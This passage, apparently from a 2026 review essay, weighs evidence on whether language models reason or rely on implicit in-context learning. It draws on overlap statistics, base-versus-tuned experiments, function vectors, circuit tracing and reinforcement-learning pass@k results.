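An overlap of six or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and an overlap of all eight about once in 320,000 times. If the models did share all eight, coincidence would be a very implausible explanation.

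But suppose eight of the tasks are easy and the other 14 are hard. Two models of similar ability would then both solve the easy eight, giving an overlap of 8 whatever mechanism each used. The overlap can be high even when the division is less clean. If six tasks are easy for both models, and each model also solves two of the remaining 16 at random, the expected overlap is 6.25. That is more than twice the chance figure, although the models have nothing in common except that the same six tasks are easy for both.

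A large overlap therefore rules out the idea that each model picks up its own random collection of abilities, but it doesn't show whether the models share a mechanism or the same tasks are easier for all of them. We would also expect overlap if models had a general ability to reason, because a weaker reasoner would tend to solve the easier part of what a stronger one solves. Lu and colleagues' prediction for the reasoning theory holds only if emergent abilities are separate and arrive unpredictably, one by one. Wei and colleagues described them roughly that way, so the argument has some force against their version of emergence, but much less against the view that models have a single imperfect ability that works better on some tasks than on others.

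Researchers who compare human and machine vision have met a similar problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether image-recognition networks use the same strategy as people, and measured whether they go wrong on the same pictures. Two observers who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ will both be right or both be wrong on a share of trials equal to

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

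even if they are independent. This can be very high. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a later study of vision models, calculates that two independent observers with 95% accuracy would agree in this sense 90.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a corrected measure,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed share. It is 0 for independent observers and 1 for observers who succeed and fail on exactly the same trials. If two models each solve 8 of 22 tasks and have six in common, they agree on 18 of the 22, because both also fail on 12. The expected share is 54% and the observed share 82%, so κ is about 0.6.

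The correction removes agreement due to accuracy alone, but not agreement due to some tasks being harder than others. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always produce the same output.

Their results also give Lu and colleagues some support, because they show that agreement is not inevitable. On two sets of altered images, the networks were highly consistent with one another, but their consistency with people was close to zero. Flan-T5 and the GPT model could also have failed to overlap, which would have counted against the theory of implicit in-context learning. However, the rival theory could account for their overlap as well.

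Language models' errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

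A defender of implicit in-context learning could attribute the overlap between Flan-T5 and GPT to a mechanism that all these models share, but similar training text or the questions themselves could equally have produced it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors in single answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The paper lists shared knowledge from similar training text, the properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, and its own check suggests that the answer key was not the main one.

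Some puzzles are harder for both people and language models, although nobody supposes that people solve puzzles with a transformer's machinery. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. Most other models showed a similar but less regular trend. The relationship is loose, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

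*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, argues that human difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for language models, since models can answer college-level science questions and still fail at tasks that young children manage. This may be true across tasks even if human difficulty predicts which puzzles of one type a model will solve. Even if it is, the confound remains, because tasks can be easy for language models in general without being easy for people. A task with short answers and plenty of similar text on the web would be easier for both Flan-T5 and GPT.

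Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* puts the median rank correlation between benchmarks at 0.73, though comparing old models with new ones inflates such figures. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, discusses two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time. The scores would look roughly the same in either case.

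A better test would be to check whether Flan-T5 and GPT agree more than two models normally do on tasks of equal difficulty, or whether they make the same mistakes within a task. Lu and colleagues made this easier by depositing their output files in a public archive as *On emergence* (2023). A more direct experiment would disable the parts of a tuned model that it uses to learn from examples, then give it instructions without examples. If the model could no longer follow them but kept its grammar and factual recall, that would be much stronger evidence for a common mechanism than any list of solved tasks.

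### Arguments from models' mistakes

Lu and colleagues also argue that their theory explains several familiar weaknesses of language models, and that a model that could reason would not have them. The strength of each argument depends on whether such a model really would lack that weakness.

A model **hallucinates** when it produces fluent but false statements. Lu and colleagues argue that a model falls back on the statistically most likely text when its prompt does not give it a clear enough context to convert into examples. They write that such hallucinations would not occur if models had emergent reasoning.

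This seems wrong for many of the most common cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The request was clear, so a lack of context does not obviously explain the errors. Reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birthday either. A person who reasons well can recognise that they do not know it, but they can still guess.

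Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would guess. They prove that, under certain conditions, a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Facts with no pattern behind them are hard to classify, so the model makes errors even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to remove the habit of guessing because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, and such guessing doesn't show that either they or models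 cannot reason.

Their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on transformers, and they apply it to reasoning models too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more general proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. If this is right, hallucination cannot be a sign that a system lacks reasoning, because a system that can reason would hallucinate too.

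Some errors fit Lu and colleagues' argument better. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, and the question contained everything needed to find it. The example is complicated by the fact that models receive text as tokens, not separate letters, but a mistake about the contents of the prompt is still better evidence about reasoning than a mistake about an unknown birthday.

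Sensitivity to prompts is better evidence. Users often have to try several wordings before a model does what they want. Lu and colleagues explain that a model can solve a task only when the wording lets it convert the instruction well, whereas a system capable of complex reasoning should understand what someone wants despite minor variations in wording.

How strongly this supports the claim depends on what is varied. People do better on clearly worded exam questions than on confusing ones, so a model that needs clear instructions may still be reasoning. It is harder to reconcile with reasoning if a model solves a puzzle about books but fails the same puzzle about cups, since the objects would make no difference to someone who had worked out the order from the clues. In-context learning, by contrast, is known to be sensitive to such details. Shen and colleagues, for instance, changed LLaMA-7B's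 output just by reordering its examples.

So the theory of implicit in-context learning predicts fragile performance more naturally than its rival does. But fragile performance is evidence against reliable reasoning, not against any ability to reason. A model might be able to reason but do so inconsistently, much as a tired student can solve an equation in x and get lost when the letter is changed to q.

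In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks the model to work through a problem step by step. Lu and colleagues suggest that listing the steps makes it easier for the model to convert the task. They add that models often reach the correct answer through steps that are wrong or contradict one another, which would not happen if the steps were real reasoning.

When a model gives a correct answer after a faulty derivation, the answer did not follow from the derivation as written. It may have come from memory or a lucky shortcut, which would fit Lu and colleagues' argument. But the model may also have calculated the answer internally and described the calculation poorly, as people do when they see a solution at once and then explain it badly.

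Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a model to write examples before its answer, and they acknowledge that the answer might be entirely independent of the examples, because they could not ensure that the model used them. If written examples are an unreliable guide to how a model reached an answer, written steps are too, so faulty steps do not prove that the model did no reasoning.

The last argument is simplicity. Researchers already agree that models can learn from examples, so a theory that uses only this ability doesn't have to assume a new one, such as emergent reasoning. In their later work, Bonial and colleagues similarly treat extrapolation and in-context learning as the default explanation until contrary evidence appears.

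But the theory also has to assume that tuned models convert instructions into a form that in-context learning can use, and Lu and colleagues leave open how this happens. The reasoning theory is simple in its own way, since a single ability would explain success with both examples and instructions. Which theory is simpler depends largely on what counts as a separate ability. If in-context learning includes working out an unfamiliar rule and applying it to a new case, many people would call that reasoning, and the two theories would differ mostly in wording.

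### The extension to GPT-4

Lu and colleagues did not test GPT-4. Their method requires a base model, and OpenAI had not made GPT-4's base version available. The most advanced OpenAI model they mention testing is text-davinci-003, which they describe as the model behind ChatGPT without the ability to chat. They nevertheless expected their findings to hold for GPT-4, because it also hallucinates and produces contradictory steps.

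This inference rests on two of the weaker arguments. If models that reason can also hallucinate and explain their own calculations poorly, then finding both faults in GPT-4 does not show whether it reasons. The experiments on smaller models also help little, because the question was whether larger models differ from them in kind.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci consider the study valuable for its time but question whether it is still relevant given later models. They mention OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on school mathematics problems. The gap between the models in the study and the newest ones has since widened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026)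 also reports a significant reduction in the model's hallucinations.

High scores alone do not refute Lu and colleagues, who hold that a tuned model's performance is a poor measure of its inherent abilities. They also predicted only that greater size alone was unlikely to produce emergent reasoning, and OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But the scores do give the theory much more to explain. In 2023, implicit in-context learning had to account for models that beat random guessing on short puzzles, whereas now it would have to account for GPT-6 Astra solving nearly all of a test that mathematicians designed to be difficult for experts.

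## Later tests: comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones

Lu and colleagues found that a tuned model and a base model solved overlapping sets of tasks, but the models came from different families and differed in many ways besides tuning. In 2025 Bigoulaeva and colleagues instruction-tuned base models with public weights themselves and compared each tuned model with its own base model. If tuning mainly makes it easier to access what a base model can already do when given examples, the tuned model and its base should be good and bad at the same tasks.

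### Five ways to test the same model

The group tuned 90 models, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, or of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. The main tuned models trained on 20,000 instructions with answers, which came from 37 existing datasets. Most of the evidence comes from LLaMA-2 13B, for which the researchers repeated the tuning three times. They compared five settings:

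| Setting | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Base, no examples | Gave the base model only the question, as a control |
| Base, real examples | Added solved examples from the task's own training data |
| Tuned | Gave the instruction-tuned model only the question |
| Example-writing | Tuned a model to write two solved examples before its answer |
| Base, written examples | Gave the base model the examples that the example-writing model had produced |

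The example-writing model is close to a literal version of implicit in-context learning. It actually writes out solved examples, and the researchers could check whether these examples helped a base model.

The scores below are some of the averages for LLaMA-2 13B, in percent. SocialIQA contains questions about social situations, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, here with four possible answers. Logical deduction includes puzzles like the one about the bookshelf. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in SNLI whether one sentence follows from another.

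| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | Tuned | Example-writing | Base, written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 | 62 | 54 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 1 | 58 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 19 | 29 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Tracking seven objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| QNLI | 50 | 52 | 51 | 62 | 61 | 48 |
| SNLI | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 | 87 | 36 |

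On SocialIQA and GSM8K, the base model with real examples did slightly better than the tuned model without any. On GSM8K, examples written by a tuned model helped nearly as much as real ones, so a tuned model can turn a question alone into examples that another model can use. These results are the study's strongest support for implicit in-context learning.

The base model's control score on GSM8K was less than 1%, while picking one of the four answers at random would score about 25%. Presumably most of the model's output did not count as an answer. So the rise to 58% partly measures whether the model could produce an answer in the right form, rather than whether it could do the mathematics.

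### What the correlation can show

The paper's main result is a statistically significant rank correlation between the tuned model and the base model with examples. The researchers ranked the tasks by score in each setting and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Calculated from the average scores on all 21 tasks, the correlation is about 0.68.

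Part of such a correlation could be an artefact of how many options each task's questions have. Guessing earns 50% on a question with two options and only 14% on one with seven, so even two models that guess would rank the tasks similarly. The control, the base model without examples, mostly guesses, and its rankings still correlate with the tuned model's at about 0.46. Subtracting the guessing score from each result, for the 16 tasks where the paper gives one, reduces the control's correlation to about 0.23. The correlation that matters to the argument, between the base model with real examples and the tuned model, is still about 0.66 after the same correction.

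Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models must be limited to extrapolating from their pretraining data, because earlier research suggests that base models have this limit and the two kinds of model have correlated scores. This does not follow, because a correlation reflects the order of the tasks and not how far the scores moved. Pupils' marks at the start and end of a school year usually correlate well, because the pupils who were ahead tend to stay ahead, but that does not mean nobody learned anything.

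The paper also reports that, among six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, tuned models solved none that base models failed when given examples. But on four of the six, both the tuned model and the base model with real examples scored within nine points of guessing. These tasks were mostly too hard for a model of this size, and two models that both fail a task will score alike even if they work differently. The scores could have differed much only on SocialIQA and GSM8K, and on those two they agreed.

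QNLI is a counterexample among the other tasks. The tuned model scored 62%, while the base model with real examples scored 51%, about what guessing would give. The tuning data included related tasks but not QNLI.

To control for related tasks, the researchers then tuned LLaMA-2 13B on everything except QNLI's group of datasets, which are all about what follows from a text. This model scored 66% on QNLI. On MNLI, another task in the group, it scored 51%, compared with 42% for the base model given examples of MNLI. Tuning on other kinds of tasks had therefore helped more than examples of the task itself. Models tuned only on tasks such as translation and summarising scored just 54% on QNLI and 38% on MNLI. The researchers see this as a sign that performance depends on how close a task is to the tuning data, though the trend was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

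A larger base model might have managed the task with examples alone. When Google's researchers replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", only the largest PaLM model learned a similar task from its prompt. But the idea that instruction tuning only brings out abilities that examples can also bring out is not quite right, at least for LLaMA-2 13B.

The clearest case is SNLI, which was in the tuning data. The tuned model that wrote the examples scored 87%, but a base model that read the same examples scored 36%. Because the examples barely helped the base model, the tuned model's success must have come mostly from how tuning had changed its weights. In the experiments with QNLI and MNLI, the rank correlation between the two settings was only 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

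### Harder prompts, Gaelic and neutral labels

Bigoulaeva and colleagues reasoned that if tuned models work in a fundamentally different way from base models, they might handle harder prompts differently. They had ChatGPT rewrite the plain wording "Question" and "Options" in six increasingly pompous versions. The last begins "For your profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny" and then presents a question from SocialIQA.

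The paper reports that the correlation held, but the individual scores show a difference between the models. With the mildest rewording, the base model with examples fell from 64% to 52%, while the tuned model stayed at about 62%. With the most pompous version, the base model scored 48% and the tuned model 53%. Tuning seems to have made the model much less sensitive to wording. Both models might still solve the problem in the same way once they have parsed it, but these scores hardly suggest that they respond similarly to difficult prompts.

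Scottish Gaelic makes the prompt harder for a model trained mainly on English. All five settings scored between 33% and 35%, and guessing would score 33%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues count this as confirmation of the correlation, but the result has the same weakness as those from the tasks that were too hard. A model with a general ability to reason would also fail if it could not read the question.

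In another check, the researchers replaced meaningful labels with neutral ones, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Input 1" and "Input 2". They expected a model that generalised better to be less affected. They report that both kinds of model did worse, but the results are mixed. The base model with examples did worse on 12 of 19 tasks. The example-writing model did worse on 11 and better on 8, and its score on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, rose from 76% to 89%. The results table has no neutral-label scores for the ordinary tuned model, and the check covered only one of the three tuning runs.

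The paper acknowledges that the models may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining, but it does not test for this. Such contamination would tend to raise the correlation for an uninteresting reason, since the base and tuned models share their pretraining and would both do well on the questions it contained. The models are also small and date from 2023. The tuned Mistral model often printed every option with a tick or a cross beside it, which made its answers hard to score. It got under 2% on GSM8K, while its base model got 62% when given examples, so the tuned model's score is very weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

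### How little tuning a model needs

Researchers have separately studied how much training it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. If it takes very little, the base model presumably already had most of the assistant's abilities.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. To test this, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. It also beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. The test prompts asked for things like advice and travel plans,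 so the result mainly concerns the quality of ordinary answers and is weak evidence about reasoning.

A more direct test compares base and tuned models token by token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama-2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked which tokens it predicted next. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's most likely one, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The two models differed most on words like "However" and "Thank", on refusals, and near the start of an answer.

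This shows that a base model can continue an answer much as a tuned model would once someone has begun it. But counting all tokens equally hides how much a few of them matter. In the answer "The leftmost book is the black one", only the word "black" shows whether the model solved the puzzle. Whether a model answers a request about the moon landing or writes more requests, as GPT-3 did, may depend on the first token alone.

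Lin and colleagues then tried to replace tuning with a prompt called URIAL, which they put before every question. It contains some general rules and three example answers in the style of a helpful assistant. On their own test, base models with this prompt matched or beat some tuned versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. Because the three examples were the same for every question, the model could only have learned from them how an assistant responds, not how to do any particular task.

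*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* goes further, reporting that instruction tuning adds no knowledge or skills. Light tuning taught models only how to begin a response and what style to use, and full tuning made their knowledge worse.

### Where examples fall short of tuning

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the URIAL prompt on more models and on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10. They also had access to the base version of GPT-4, which Lu and colleagues had not been able to test. With the prompt's three examples, base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the opening question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama-3 70B averaged 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after tuning. Only two of the older base models did better than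 their tuned versions on the opening question.

Adding examples to the prompt helped, but only up to about 10 to 30. When there were few examples, tuning a model on them gave similar results on opening questions to putting them in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with between 3 and 30 examples, and tuning took at least 2,000 to match it. Tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though the tuned models had also trained on single exchanges. Prompting did worse there partly because each example contained only one exchange, and adding two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.43.

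Another of their results is a problem for Lu and colleagues, because it weakens the assumption that a base model needs either examples or tuning before it can understand an instruction. Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on opening questions without examples and 7.00 with them, when the researchers always took the model's most probable next token and penalised repetition. So a base model can follow many ordinary instructions without examples if the people running it choose its output carefully. This does not contradict the finding that base models mostly guess on reasoning tasks without examples. An, Kim and Kim make a related case in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They tuned models on responses alone, without the instructions that had prompted them, to test whether pretraining already teaches models to understand instructions.

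Reasoning also benefits more than style from further tuning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models learned the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, but their performance on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising as a power law with the number of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a November 2026 experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, a small amount of tuning was likewise enough to teach form, while reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning.

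These findings seem to conflict partly because "superficial" is vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. Suppose someone has a model θ and wants to reach a score of δ on a task T. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that gets there:

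C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, and its length in bits measures how much information someone has to add to the model. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a short paragraph of text) was enough for Olmo 3 32B, an open base model, to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. A program that short could not contain a method for solving word problems from scratch, so nearly everything the model needed was already in its weights. The shortest programs were mostly prompts with examples, while tuning on small amounts of data did better at medium lengths.

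The base models needed far more information to reach their best scores. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, reached its highest GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training lets much shorter programs achieve it. Their summary is reasonable but incomplete, because post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems.

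All of this fits the claim that instruction tuning mostly draws on abilities a base model already has, but a short prompt could be bringing out either an ability to reason or an ability to learn from examples.

### Function vectors

Instead of comparing scores, researchers can look for the machinery directly, by changing parts of a model and observing what happens to its output.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that when a model reads examples of a task, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of that task, which they call a function vector. It is a list of numbers that represents something like "give the capital of this country". To find the heads, the researchers measured how much each one contributes to the right answer:

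1. They gave the model prompts such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:", for which it correctly produced "Cairo". They recorded each head's output at the last token and averaged it over many such prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The prompt no longer showed what the task was, and "Cairo" became less likely.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt again, but replaced the output of one head with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer:

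effect = p(Cairo | shuffled prompt, one head replaced) − p(Cairo | shuffled prompt)

For example, if replacing the head raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, its effect is 0.07. Most heads have almost no effect. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

When the researchers added this vector to the model's internal calculation, the model performed the task on prompts with no examples, and even in the middle of ordinary text. To some extent, they could also add two vectors together to make the model perform a more complex task. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because they changed something in the model and its behaviour changed as predicted.

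*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors worked mainly when taken from particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In its tests on Google's Gemma 3 models, the vectors did not get the models to perform a task without examples.

### Whether instructions and examples use the same heads

If a tuned model processes instructions with the same mechanism it uses for examples, "Map a country to its capital city" should activate roughly the same heads as the list of countries and capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracting function vectors from both instructions and examples. Their comparison prompts contained text unrelated to the task, such as ordinary prose or instructions for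 something else, instead of shuffled answers.

Vectors from instructions worked too. In the best models, adding one raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no other instruction or example. But the heads that mattered most for instructions were mostly different from those that mattered most for examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, the two sets shared seven in the three-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. These counts were the same before and after post-training.

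The overlap is small, but it is at least ten times what chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 heads would share an average of 0.6 heads in the three-billion-parameter model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the larger model, which has 1,024. However, some of the shared heads may be ones that help with any task.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, though the untuned Llama with eight billion parameters gained nothing from the combination at the layer the researchers used. The improvement is consistent with the two vectors carrying different information. But in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so the benefit may come partly from a stronger push in the same direction.

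How much this weakens the case for implicit in-context learning depends on how one interprets the idea. On a strong reading, a tuned model converts an instruction into the same internal state that examples would produce, then proceeds in the same way. The results count against this reading, because post-training did not noticeably change the heads that respond to examples or make the two kinds of prompt share more heads. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training creates another way of working out the task.

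On a weaker reading, a model takes in instructions and examples differently but then uses common machinery to carry out the task. This fits the evidence rather well. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were more alike. Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this raised accuracy nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the tuned ones. Those base models could already do the tasks but had lacked a signal for which task to do. Someone who believes that models reason can also accept this weaker reading.

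These results don't rule out a common representation, as Davidson and colleagues point out, since other methods might find one. The models were also small, and in most of the tasks the input was a single word with one right answer. Lu and colleagues' theory is about logic puzzles and similar problems, for which nobody has done the same comparison.

### How a model adds two numbers

Function vectors help explain how a model identifies the task as naming a capital, but not how it gets from Egypt to Cairo. For arithmetic, there is some direct evidence about the step from question to answer. In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model, answers simple questions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from "features", patterns of activity that people can often interpret, and followed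 how the features influence one another in producing an answer. They then checked some of these links by altering features in the original model.

One prompt was 36 + 59, with no worked examples. The model computed the sum along two main paths in parallel. One path estimated the sum at somewhere around the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit using something like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

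When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That description didn't match what the model had done, which is a good reason to be cautious about Lu and colleagues' argument from faulty steps.

The feature the model used to add 6 and 9 in 36 + 59 was also active in quite different texts, including a reference to a journal article where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. So the model had not simply memorised that 36 + 59 is 95. During pretraining it had apparently learned parts of a method that it could use wherever a sum came up, even when nobody had asked for arithmetic.

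Supporters of context-directed extrapolation can correctly describe the model's method of addition as a prior that the prompt selected, but the prompt contained no examples to learn from. For a two-digit sum, whether to call the addition reasoning is partly a matter of taste. The tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and nobody has used it to trace a long proof.

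## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Lu and colleagues based their conclusions on models tuned to follow instructions, and such tuning seems mostly to make a base model's abilities easier to use. Current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes this training as central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle find methods that nobody showed it, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go.

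### Training on answers that a program can check

One common version of this training, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes a group of G separate solutions, often eight. The solutions differ because software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program checks the final answers. Solution i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the quality of the working.
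3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result is the solution's advantage:

 Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

 where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable.

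Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

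This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its tries, all eight solutions in a group will fail 92.3% of the time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the effect on problems that chain four operations on a string of letters. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3% accuracy. When the model first trained on worked solutions, it reached about 40% on one set of problems and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%.

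So this kind of training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. It might still add abilities, because training changes what the model does occasionally. A solution that would come up once in a million tries at the start might come up once in a hundred after the model has learned from easier problems.

### What repeated tries measure

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

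1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented test with only two problems:

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Training made the model nearly four times as accurate on a single try, but the model almost lost the ability to solve problem B. An ordinary benchmark score would show only the improvement.

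Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Over one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

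Luck does not seem to be the main explanation for these results, though a model given hundreds of tries may sometimes hit on the right number by chance. Several of the experiments use AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even picking numbers at random would give a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with valid working. On AIME, five of the six they could judge did, though that is a tiny sample. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

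Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions anyway. They measured each solution's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probability on average. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and cannot go beyond it.

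This test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, and because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide the ones that matter most. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten of them a probability of only 1% each. The perplexity is less than 5% higher than if those ten were certain, but the whole solution is 10²⁰ times less probable. A solution could therefore have an ordinary perplexity and still depend on choices that the base model would almost never make together.

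### Why some problems drop out

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examined which problems a model stops solving after reinforcement learning. Training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems from 10.2% to 25.1%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, barely changed, going from 69.1% to 68.3%. But it fell by 39 points among problems that the base model had solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of its tries.

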